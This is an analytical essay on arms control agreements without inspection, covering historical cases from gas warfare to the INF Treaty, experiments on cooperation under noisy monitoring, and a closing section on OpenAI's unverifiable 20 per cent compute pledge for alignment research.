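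A change in the weapons themselves would be a better test. Guterres warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making the destructive use of biology faster and more accessible. If germ weapons also became accurate and reliable, and capable states with dangerous rivals still did without them, it would be hard to keep saying that the weapons were simply unattractive. The poisonings are a small, discouraging preview. The drawbacks that put generals off, such as wind, delay and the danger to their own troops, hardly matter when the target is one man. At least one government, and probably two, found a toxin useful for that purpose, used it despite the treaty, and then denied it.

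## Case comparisons with other agreements that had little or no inspection

The ban on biological weapons may be a poor guide to unverified agreements in general, because these weapons have drawbacks that few others share. Governments have also made promises, with little or no inspection, about poison gas, warships, nuclear tests, short-range nuclear weapons and commercial hacking. The table compares what the parties to each promised, what they could see by national means, how a breach was discovered, how the other parties responded, and what remained afterwards. The last two rows are included for contrast. In both, American intelligence detected a breach, but the outcomes were opposite.

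| Case | Promise | Visible by national means | How a breach surfaced | What others did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva Protocol: Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36** | No gas or germs in war | Victims and residues | Red Cross doctors treated the wounded | Added no penalty for the gas | The ban, still without inspectors |
| **Geneva Protocol: Iraq, 1980s** | The same | The same | UN specialists confirmed it in 1984 | Condemned it, at first without naming Iraq | The ban, and later a stronger treaty with inspectors |
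| **Naval limits, 1922–36** | Caps on large warships | Ships and guns, but not exact weight | Excess weight emerged slowly; Japan left openly | Little, until Japan left | No limits on Japan after 1936 |
| **Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61** | No tests during talks | Tests in the air, but not all underground | Moscow announced it | The United States resumed testing | A narrower treaty in 1963 |
| **Tactical nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92** | Deep cuts in short-range weapons | Little of what was in storage | No agreed breach, but lasting disputes | Asked questions and complained | Most of the cuts |
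| **US–China cyber understanding, 2015** | No state theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Some intrusions, but seldom their purpose | Security firms and prosecutors traced hackers | Charges and tariffs | A disputed promise |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89** | Early-warning radars only at the border | The whole building | American intelligence found it | Demanded its removal for six years | The treaty, without the radar |
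| **Russia's missile, 2014–19** | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Launchers and flight tests | American intelligence pieced tests together | Protested, then withdrew | No treaty |

### Gas attacks in plain sight

Because the Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, it depends less on inspectors than the other agreements. Many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so for them it was a promise not to use these weapons first.

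Italy joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935, shortly before Italy invaded it. From December 1935 Italian aircraft attacked soldiers and villagers with mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Foreign Red Cross doctors treated the casualties, and Ethiopia complained to the League of Nations. The League's members had already imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, though not on oil, which Italy badly needed. They imposed no further sanctions for the gas attacks, and they lifted the existing ones in July 1936, after Italy had won. Britain and France had hoped to keep Italy on their side against Germany. The Italian defence ministry admitted the gas attacks only in 1996.

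Iraq, a member of the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and soon added the nerve agent tabun. Iran flew some of the wounded to European hospitals, and in March 1984 UN specialists confirmed that both agents had been used. The Security Council condemned the attacks that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. The United States restricted exports of some chemicals, but it also restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and gave Iraq intelligence, because it feared an Iranian victory. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people.

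Better verification would have changed little in either war. The evidence was good, but the governments that could have punished the attacker had other priorities.

Iraq's chemical attacks prompted the UN to create a mechanism for investigating alleged use, and they gave diplomats a reason to finish the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans possession and provides for inspections. But the talks had begun before the attacks, and the end of the Cold War probably helped at least as much.

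Inspectors did not prevent the next serious breach. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American strikes, and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out that other states did not rush to use chemical weapons in response. They argue that publicly identifying a violator and making a serious effort to enforce the rules show that a treaty is working as intended. That is a reasonable judgement about the norm against chemical weapons, but a generous one about how well the treaty protects people, because Syrian forces carried out further attacks after international investigators first named them in 2016.

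### Warships, which spies could count

In the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, the main naval powers capped the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships, with no inspectors to check compliance. According to Coe and Vaynman, the British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because there was "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so a rival had time to notice and respond.

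A warship's weight was harder to judge than the number of ships. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses but was too confident that it would readily detect a large one. Italy built heavy cruisers more than a tenth over the 10,000-ton limit. Germany, which had its own naval agreement with Britain, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced over 41,000, and British naval intelligence largely believed the figure. After leaving the treaties, Japan built the even larger *Yamato* behind screens, and the Americans badly underestimated its size. Warships were easy to count partly because most governments did not try very hard to hide them.

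Still, the treaties limited the number of battleships for over a decade, which mattered more than a few thousand extra tons. They stopped binding Japan when it lawfully withdrew, two years after giving notice in December 1934, and no discovery of cheating caused their collapse.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained soldiers who did not appear in its peacetime army. Checking would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to see that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister responsible for the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain needed to hide the shortage from France as well as from possible enemies. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against German attack, and the French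 might stop believing the promise if they saw how low the stocks were.

Germany did have inspectors, because the Treaty of Versailles had forced it to disarm after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought this supervision worked, and infer that inspectors could have verified wider limits on land and air forces. But Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) write in *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* that the inspectorate was too small, that its "surprise" visits were almost always known in advance, and that German firms developed weapons abroad. The officials' beliefs are enough to explain how they bargained, but they are weak evidence that inspections would have succeeded.

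### A pause in nuclear testing

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing a treaty to do so, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each had just rushed through a series of tests, so they gave up little by pausing at first. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from the radioactive debris, but they had trouble distinguishing small underground tests from earthquakes. In 1959 American physicists calculated that a cheating country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

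The commitment weakened before anyone openly abandoned it. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. American scientists at Los Alamos also began secret safety experiments with nuclear yields below that of a pound of high explosive. The United States did not count these as weapons tests. The Soviet Union might have disagreed if it had known about them, but the laboratory did not publish its account until 1987.

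At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the tests began the next day. It carried out more than 50 in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, of about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, yet President Kennedy had received no clear warning. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

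Iklé had published his essay on what follows detection that January, and these events support two of his points. The injured side needed time to restore the earlier situation, and the Soviet Union gained a lead in test data during the delay. World opinion also had little effect. Leaders of non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test and barely criticised the test.

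Yet in 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no inspectors, and it left out underground tests, for which the two sides had failed to agree on a number of inspections. The United States could detect most violations for itself, so Kennedy did not have to trust Khrushchev more than he had in 1961.

### Promises about weapons in storage

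On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev promised similar steps eight days later, and Bush and Yeltsin added to these commitments in January 1992. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the parallel statements were not legally binding and did not provide for data exchange or verification. Gorbachev also proposed a verifiable treaty, but Washington was not prepared to negotiate one.

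The informal approach was fast, while a treaty might have taken years. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart. In Azerbaijan, members of a nationalist movement had tried to seize nuclear weapons.

The two sides soon disagreed over what the promises meant. Both had agreed to put some warheads in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from operating ship and aircraft bases, while Russia counted any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. The presidents had also expressed their promises as fractions of their stockpiles without saying how large the stockpiles were. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its Soviet-era tactical weapons by 75 per cent, but the number left can't be calculated without a starting figure. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet weapons in 1991, which would leave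 about 5,000, including those waiting to be dismantled.

Russian statements and actions did not always match. Six months after reporting that the work was almost complete, Moscow said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives. Yet in 2007 the general in charge of the warheads announced that Russia had eliminated the last ones for ground-launched weapons and that its overall cut exceeded the promised 64 per cent. In 2018 the foreign ministry called the initiatives "fully relevant" again. American officials have doubted that Russia did everything it promised, and nobody outside Russia can determine whether it did.

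Sokov and Potter consider the initiatives a success because the two sides removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. The American part is well documented. Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the total US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

It is less clear how much of this the promises caused. The American military chiefs had proposed giving up even more naval weapons than Bush did, and the Russian armed forces could hardly guard the weapons they had. Both governments probably would have made large cuts anyway, but the exchange let them do so sooner and at the same time. The cuts are also partly reversible. The same Russian general said in 2007 that his country could put the weapons back on ships if necessary, and in 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station some in Belarus.

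### The Chinese hacking pledge

On 25 September 2015 President Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. The two governments also agreed on a procedure for requesting help against hackers and a dialogue scheduled twice a year to review the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), a transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, shows two weak points in the agreement. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words.

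The best public measurement comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins for its customers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or working in its interests. Of these intrusions, 182 affected networks in the United States and 80 affected those elsewhere. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of FireEye's monthly counts of active intrusions: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016.

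News coverage credited the pledge. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, cited a 90 per cent fall in two years and said China appeared to be keeping its word. FireEye itself disagreed about the cause, because the decline had begun more than a year before the two presidents met. It suggested several reasons:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for private jobs.
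- Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, starting with FireEye's own 2013 report on one army unit.
- The United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was openly preparing sanctions by the summer of 2015.

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their own approach had worked.

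The pledge cannot explain the start of the fall, as FireEye says, but slightly more than half of the drop in the three figures above came after July 2015. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten active intrusions a month from that autumn, so the decline was steepest around the threat of sanctions and the summit. FireEye thought the hackers might have held back to spare Xi embarrassment during the visit. If that were the whole reason, the numbers should have risen again afterwards, but they had not by May 2016. The threat and the pledge may have sped up a decline that was already under way, though they came too close together for the data to separate their effects.

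FireEye's count covers only the intrusions it could see, and the latest figures may be too low because victims often take months to discover an intruder. The count would also fall if hackers got better at avoiding detection. FireEye plotted only the combined monthly total and did not separate out the 80 intrusions in countries other than the United States. China had promised those countries nothing before September 2015, so an equally steep fall there would point to its internal reforms rather than the agreement.

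The pledge is also hard to verify because, like the ban on biological weapons, it depends on purpose. FireEye saw a group collecting files on navigation software, which could help an army or a company. An observer who cannot see how the stolen files are used cannot tell whether the break-in was permitted espionage or a violation.

By 2018 American agencies differed on whether China was keeping to the 2015 understanding. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, reported that the trade representative's office had accused China of breaking it, while the State Department said it was still monitoring and might seek more talks. That December, American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, and the American and British governments said that China had broken its promise. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* concluded that the understanding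 had modified China's espionage without stopping it, which fits the evidence better than calling it a success or a failure. Britain had obtained a similar promise soon after the summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*.

### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against missiles. Such a defence needed huge radars that took five to seven years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outward. American officials expected satellites to detect any violation quickly.

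In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing northeast. One of its buildings eventually stood 270 feet tall, but work had probably gone on for a year or more before the Americans noticed, perhaps because they had no reason to search that region.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its design and position were poorly suited to that. According to Koch and colleagues, former Soviet officials later said that the government chose Krasnoyarsk because a lawful site in the far north stood on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. They said the government knew that Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected Washington to treat this as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials suspected that the radar was part of preparations for a national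 missile defence. The available evidence does not rule out either motive.

From 1985 Gorbachev's government tried to bargain over the radar. It offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain. It then offered to remove the equipment if Washington promised to stay in the ABM Treaty, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. The Americans insisted on demolition. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to this without conditions, and the next month Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation". He said it had taken the political leaders four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues do not find this credible, because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum on how to defend the radar in November 1987.

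The United States imposed little punishment. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on strategic weapons, but he imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with old agreements was essential for new ones, but he signed a new one nine months later. Koch and colleagues credit the result to American persistence and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. Both probably mattered, though persistence had achieved nothing before Gorbachev came to power.

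The Americans accused the same Soviet leaders over the radar and the germ programme at almost the same time. Shevardnadze admitted the radar in October 1989, but ten months later he handed over a flat denial about biological weapons. The Americans had pictures of the radar, it was unfinished, and giving it up meant losing little beyond the money already spent. Admitting to germ weapons would have revealed a great deal that the West did not know and angered generals who still wanted the programme. Denial was less useful for the radar because the Americans could see it, though that was not the only difference between the two cases.

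The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy their missiles, but inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Russia later began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials eventually explained that Russia had fired it from a fixed launcher to a distance within the banned range, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and from a mobile launcher to a permitted distance. They had to combine evidence from both kinds of test to conclude that Russia had built a banned weapon.

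The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but for several years it did not name the missile, partly to protect its sources. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the United States meant. When the United States named the missile in 2017, Russia acknowledged that it existed, said its range was lawful, and accused the United States of violations of its own. The United States put export restrictions on two Russian companies and won the support of its NATO allies. It left the treaty in August 2019 and within weeks tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

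Nothing suggests that the Americans were less sure about the missile than about the radar, but other circumstances differed. Russia had finished and deployed the missile, and Putin had complained for years that the treaty bound his country while its neighbours built such weapons. Washington had a similar complaint about China, which had many intermediate-range missiles and had never joined the treaty. Neither government wanted the treaty enough to make the concession that would have saved it. Russia offered to hold back its missiles if the United States did the same, but in 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that restraint.

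### What so few cases can show

Eight episodes are too few to test many explanations. If agreements differ on five yes-or-no features, such as whether they have inspectors or more than two parties, there are 32 possible combinations, and at most eight can appear in the table. The cases also influenced one another, because Washington and Moscow were the main parties to four of the seven agreements and each remembered how the other had behaved before.

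Undetected cheating is missing from the record. In 1985, this table would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty with one disputed outbreak of disease. The entry for tactical nuclear weapons could change in the same way if Russia opened its archives. The naval record is fuller mainly because Germany and Japan lost a war and their enemies could examine what they had built.

How researchers choose cases can also distort their results. Koch and colleagues study four agreements, all of them broken, and conclude among other things that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat. They concede that the sample may look skewed and reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. But comparing how often different governments cheat also requires counting the agreements they kept. Their finding that agreements between two states are easier to enforce rests on the radar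 case alone, and the INF Treaty, also between two states, was not successfully enforced.

Governments may also have kept these promises because they were easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties in general. The pause in nuclear testing began when both sides had just finished a round of tests, and the presidents gave up tactical weapons that their armed forces no longer much wanted. Such agreements are weak evidence of whether a government would keep a promise that required it to give up something it wanted.

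Despite these doubts, a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that detecting a violation does not determine the outcome. Iraq kept using gas after the UN had confirmed it, while the Soviet Union tore down its radar and Russia kept its missile. In December 1926, Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, told parliament in detail how Germany was evading the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies already knew most of it. They withdrew their inspectors the following month and continued removing their troops from Germany on schedule.

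Governments also seem to prefer to limit what they can watch for themselves. They limited battleships but not aircraft, and nuclear tests in the air but not underground. Officials wrote down why they accepted one limit and refused another, so the evidence for this preference does not depend on counting successes. When governments accepted promises about things they could not see, it was usually because they did not much want the weapon, were in a hurry, or had a penalty ready, as with Chinese hacking.

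The cases give more limited support to Egel and Vaynman's view that cheating need not end an agreement or prevent the next one. The Geneva Protocol survived two breaches, and the ABM Treaty outlasted the radar by more than a decade. The INF Treaty lasted five years after the public accusation and ended because the United States decided to leave. A broken treaty can still be worth keeping if it supplies information. Egel and Vaynman cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but the flights still helped it respond to Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. It could also show the results to others without exposing its spies. This argument is weaker for an agreement with no monitoring, because the injured state loses less information by leaving.

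Vague terms caused trouble regardless of how well the parties could monitor each other. The terms "central storage", "commercial advantage" and "space tracking", the last used to describe a radar's purpose, each allowed a government to claim that it was keeping its commitments. In 1991 the presidents could have defined central storage and stated how many weapons they had at the start without allowing any inspections.

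## Statistical studies and experiments on cheating and forgiveness

Eight historical cases are too few to show how common unmonitored agreements are, or how much difference monitoring makes. Large samples of treaties help show how common these agreements are, but are less useful for measuring the effect of monitoring. In laboratory games, researchers can control exactly what each player learns about the other, though the players are students rather than governments.

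### How many treaties provide for monitoring

*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) examines ordinary international agreements alongside famous ones, using a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders recorded the problems the states were trying to solve, and another recorded what the agreements provided.

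*Monitoring provisions*, a later chapter of the same book (Koremenos 2016), reports that about 60 per cent of the agreements in the sample provided for monitoring, though the introduction gives the figure as "just over half". The share was 89 per cent for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary ones. Koremenos finds that states are most likely to arrange monitoring when they are very uncertain about what their partners will do.

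By this measure the BWC is unusual for a disarmament treaty, but the 89 per cent includes some weak arrangements, since an agreement counts as monitored even if states only report on themselves. Formal punishments are less common in security agreements than in economic or human rights agreements, almost half of which have them. Iklé's complaint that governments think too little about what happens after cheating is detected therefore seems to apply well beyond the nuclear test ban he had in mind.

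The sample contains only agreements that entered into force, so it omits any disarmament proposals that states abandoned because they could not agree on inspections. The rate of monitoring may therefore be high partly because states seldom sign disarmament agreements that they cannot monitor.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some have intrusive inspections and others only self-reporting. Vaynman argues that this is because governments respond to political upheaval in the other country, such as a new leader or public unrest, which makes them less sure of their earlier judgement.

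A government that used to trust the other side but is now less sure seeks reassurance through a formal agreement with light monitoring. A government that used to expect cheating but now sees some chance of compliance will risk an agreement if the monitoring is strict. Vaynman opens with the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That September, American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped to produce the treaty.

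### Why monitored treaties can look worse

These studies explain how states design agreements, but not whether monitoring makes states comply. A researcher might try to find out by comparing violations of monitored and unmonitored treaties. If Vaynman is right, the comparison would be misleading, because governments insist on strict monitoring where they most fear cheating. Monitoring also brings more violations to light. Some invented numbers show how far this could distort the result:

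| | Little temptation, no monitoring | Strong temptation, monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that someone breaks | 5% | 20% (40% if unmonitored) |
| Share of these breaches that others discover | 30% | 90% |
| Agreements with a recorded breach | 1.5% | 18% |

In this example, monitoring halves the rate of cheating, but the monitored agreements have twelve times as many recorded breaches. Downs and colleagues describe a version of the same problem when they warn about easy promises.

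How long an agreement lasts does not show whether its parties complied. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union cheated, whereas the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had inspectors for its first 13 years, ended in 2019. Successful agreements can also go unnoticed. The convention that demilitarised the Åland Islands in the Baltic after the First World War gets little attention, mainly because so little has gone wrong.

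*Arms control agreements*, a thesis covering 1816 to 1987, examines military spending and international conflict before and after states signed treaties. It finds different patterns for treaties that limit weapons and treaties that set humanitarian rules for war. But states choose when to sign, often because a war has ended or money has run short, and either event could reduce military spending without a treaty. To isolate the effect of information, a researcher would have to decide at random who gets it, which is possible only in an experiment.

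### Cooperation when the evidence is noisy

The usual experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Because they will probably play each other again, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Researchers make this harder by adding random errors to what the players see.

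In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) ran such a game with 240 students at Ohio State University. In each round, players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15. After each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another with the same partner.

Most of the students could not see what their partner had chosen. Instead, both players saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The computer added a random amount to this number, much as changes in demand disturb the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. Under low noise, the number typically differed from its average by about 1.4, so it was a useful clue. Under high noise, it typically differed by about 14, which almost completely hid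 the two-point drop caused by a defection.

For comparison, one group saw no number. Another saw choices exactly but changed partners after every round, so players had no ongoing relationship to protect. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that students achieved after some practice, and the largest share that self-interested players using the same strategy could sustain in theory.

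| What the players saw | Theoretical maximum | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact choices | 100% | 84.5% |
| Low noise | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Medium noise | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| High noise | 0% | 46.7% |
| Exact choices, new partner each round | 0% | 41.8% |
| Nothing | 0% | 27.0% |

As the theory of repeated games predicts, players cooperated less as the noise increased. But they cooperated less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low, and more than that maximum when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both differences, because a mistake usually reduces cooperation when players are mostly cooperating and increases it when they are mostly defecting.

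The group that saw nothing most closely resembles an agreement that nobody can check. Its players still achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, but they cooperated less as they gained experience. Cooperation increased in the three groups where theory allows it. In the last match, 85 per cent of the players in those three groups began by cooperating, compared with 41 per cent in the other groups. This suggests that goodwill can start some cooperation without information but does not easily sustain it.

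### Excusing a first breach

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) changed some of the players' actions instead of obscuring what players saw. They recruited 384 people at Harvard. A player could pay 2 units to give the partner a larger benefit, or pay nothing and give nothing. In the main version, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice, but they could not tell whether a partner who gave nothing had chosen to. After each round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another.

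This resembles a common problem in arms control, where a government may know that something harmful happened but not whether the other government intended it. Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency, which means continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing the partner. The figures below are for the version in which cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost the cooperator.

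| Choices reversed | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A few errors made players much more patient and did not reduce cooperation. With more errors, cooperation fell, but players were still more forgiving than when every defection was deliberate. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

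This was sensible given the error rate. With one choice in eight reversed, a partner who always means to cooperate has a 66 per cent chance of appearing to defect at least once in eight rounds, so a player who never forgives a defection will usually end up punishing an honest partner. The chance that such a partner appears to defect twice in a row in those rounds is only about 10 per cent. Waiting for a second defection in a row therefore avoids most false alarms, and a player who always defects will still usually be exposed by the second round.

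Leniency can be worthwhile even when the partner is probably a cheat. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 23 per cent of players in the four-to-one version always tried to defect. If everyone else meant to cooperate at first, about two in three of the partners who defected in the first round were habitual defectors. Another round of cooperation cost only 2 units, while an honest partner could bring in several units a round for seven more rounds on average, so a one-in-three chance of keeping such a partner was well worth spending the 2 units.

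Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people actually used. In the four-to-one version, the highest-earning of these strategies was to cooperate unless the partner had defected twice in a row. Someone who never forgave a defection would have earned 19 per cent less, and someone who always defected would have earned 29 per cent less.

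Patience was a good strategy only when there was enough to gain from cooperation. When cooperation gave the partner just 1.5 times what it cost, always defecting was the best strategy, and players cooperated only 32 per cent of the time. Leniency was also much rarer, at 17 or 29 per cent (the paper gives both figures). In theory, this version has no equilibrium in which players cooperate, and the result supports this.

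A lenient player can also be exploited. If a player excuses every isolated defection, an opponent can defect every other round without being punished. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that defecting once at the start and then behaving leniently would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used in the four-to-one version, but nobody seems to have tried it. A government with time and advisers might well try it.

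The players were probably not lenient out of kindness. At the end, Fudenberg and colleagues gave them money they could share with a stranger, and those who gave more had been no more lenient in the main game. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records one replication of the study, which succeeded.

Players in both experiments were lenient, but in different ways. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that most players reacted only to the latest number, cooperating if it was above a threshold and defecting if it was below. They did not wait for a second bad number, but the common part of the estimated threshold fell as noise increased, so a number had to be worse before they punished. They also returned to cooperation as soon as the number recovered, without the fixed period of punishment in Green and Porter's model.

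A later experiment supports the case for leniency. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared exact information, noisy information that both players shared, and noisy information that each player saw privately, which is the most like secret intelligence. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions, and their strategies were more complex and more lenient when the information was noisy.

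### From students to governments

These experiments can establish cause and effect because the researchers controlled how good the players' information was. But the players were anonymous, had equal power and won small sums (Fudenberg and colleagues paid $22 on average). They could not hire spies, question a defector, or protest in private before deciding what to do. A government also has to persuade its allies and its own officials, who may disagree about what the evidence means.

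The experiments differ most from real agreements in how much harm a wrong judgment can do. A student who excused a deliberate defection lost 2 units and could stop cooperating in the next round. A government that excuses a rival's secret work on a weapon may give the rival time to finish it. Leniency therefore makes more sense for a late declaration or an ambiguous shipment than for a bomb filled with a banned agent.

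Players in both experiments also knew how much noise to expect. Governments have to guess how often an innocent laboratory will look suspicious, and a government that guesses too high will excuse real cheating. Waiting for a second piece of evidence does little harm only if that evidence is likely to arrive soon. In the Harvard game, a deliberate defector had a seven-in-eight chance of visibly defecting in each round, whereas the Soviet Union hid most of its programme for over a decade.

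The experiments suggest that punishment need not end cooperation. Players could punish for a round or two and then resume cooperating, but a government that answers a breach by leaving the treaty cannot easily rejoin. Egel and Vaynman point out that some newer agreements allow responses short of withdrawal. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the other parties could restore sanctions, and Iran could have them lifted again by reversing its violation. Such a provision allows forgiveness, but the parties still have to agree that the violation has stopped.

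### How citizens want to respond

In survey experiments, researchers ask people what their government should do about a violation. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the answers. For example, a foreign country has broken a treaty in one version and never signed it in the other.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for making restraint on emissions at home depend on restraint abroad. People were more willing to impose economic sanctions on a heavy polluter or shame it in public, especially if it was violating a treaty, but the treaty seems to have created little desire to pollute more in return.

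Western governments made a similar distinction over biological weapons when they put pressure on Moscow but did not resume making such weapons. But climate change is an imperfect guide to arms control, because extra pollution harms the country that produces it and other countries can estimate it fairly well. A secret weapon might frighten people into wanting their own. An experiment on arms agreements would need to offer retaliation, withdrawal and renegotiation as separate choices, and to vary the strength of the evidence.

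Survey respondents also bear none of the consequences of the sanctions they recommend, and they do not have to weigh sanctions against other aims, as Western leaders had to in 1990. Public opinion can affect the response to a violation only if people learn of it, and Western governments at first kept Pasechnik's evidence private.

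## The record of AI promises that outsiders could not check

Since 2023, AI developers have made public promises about safety, some of which only the company itself can check. The record is short, and corporate promises differ from treaties because a company that promises restraint usually gets none from its rivals in return and can change its mind without leaving a legal agreement. But one of these promises closely resembles an unverifiable limit on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

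### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than humans. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so later purchases did not increase it. OpenAI promised it "over the next four years", which gave the company until July 2027 but set no schedule. The announcement assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute, although people inside and outside OpenAI generally took the pledge to be for the Superalignment team. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not work out how large the promised fifth was.

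The pledge might require little, as an invented example shows. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, used 50 in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 750 units in four years, and the promised 20 would be less than 3 per cent of that total. If it spread the 20 units evenly, they would fall from 10 per cent of its computing in the first year to just over 1 per cent in the fourth.

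Less than a year after the announcement, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a much smaller allocation in a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent, which could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

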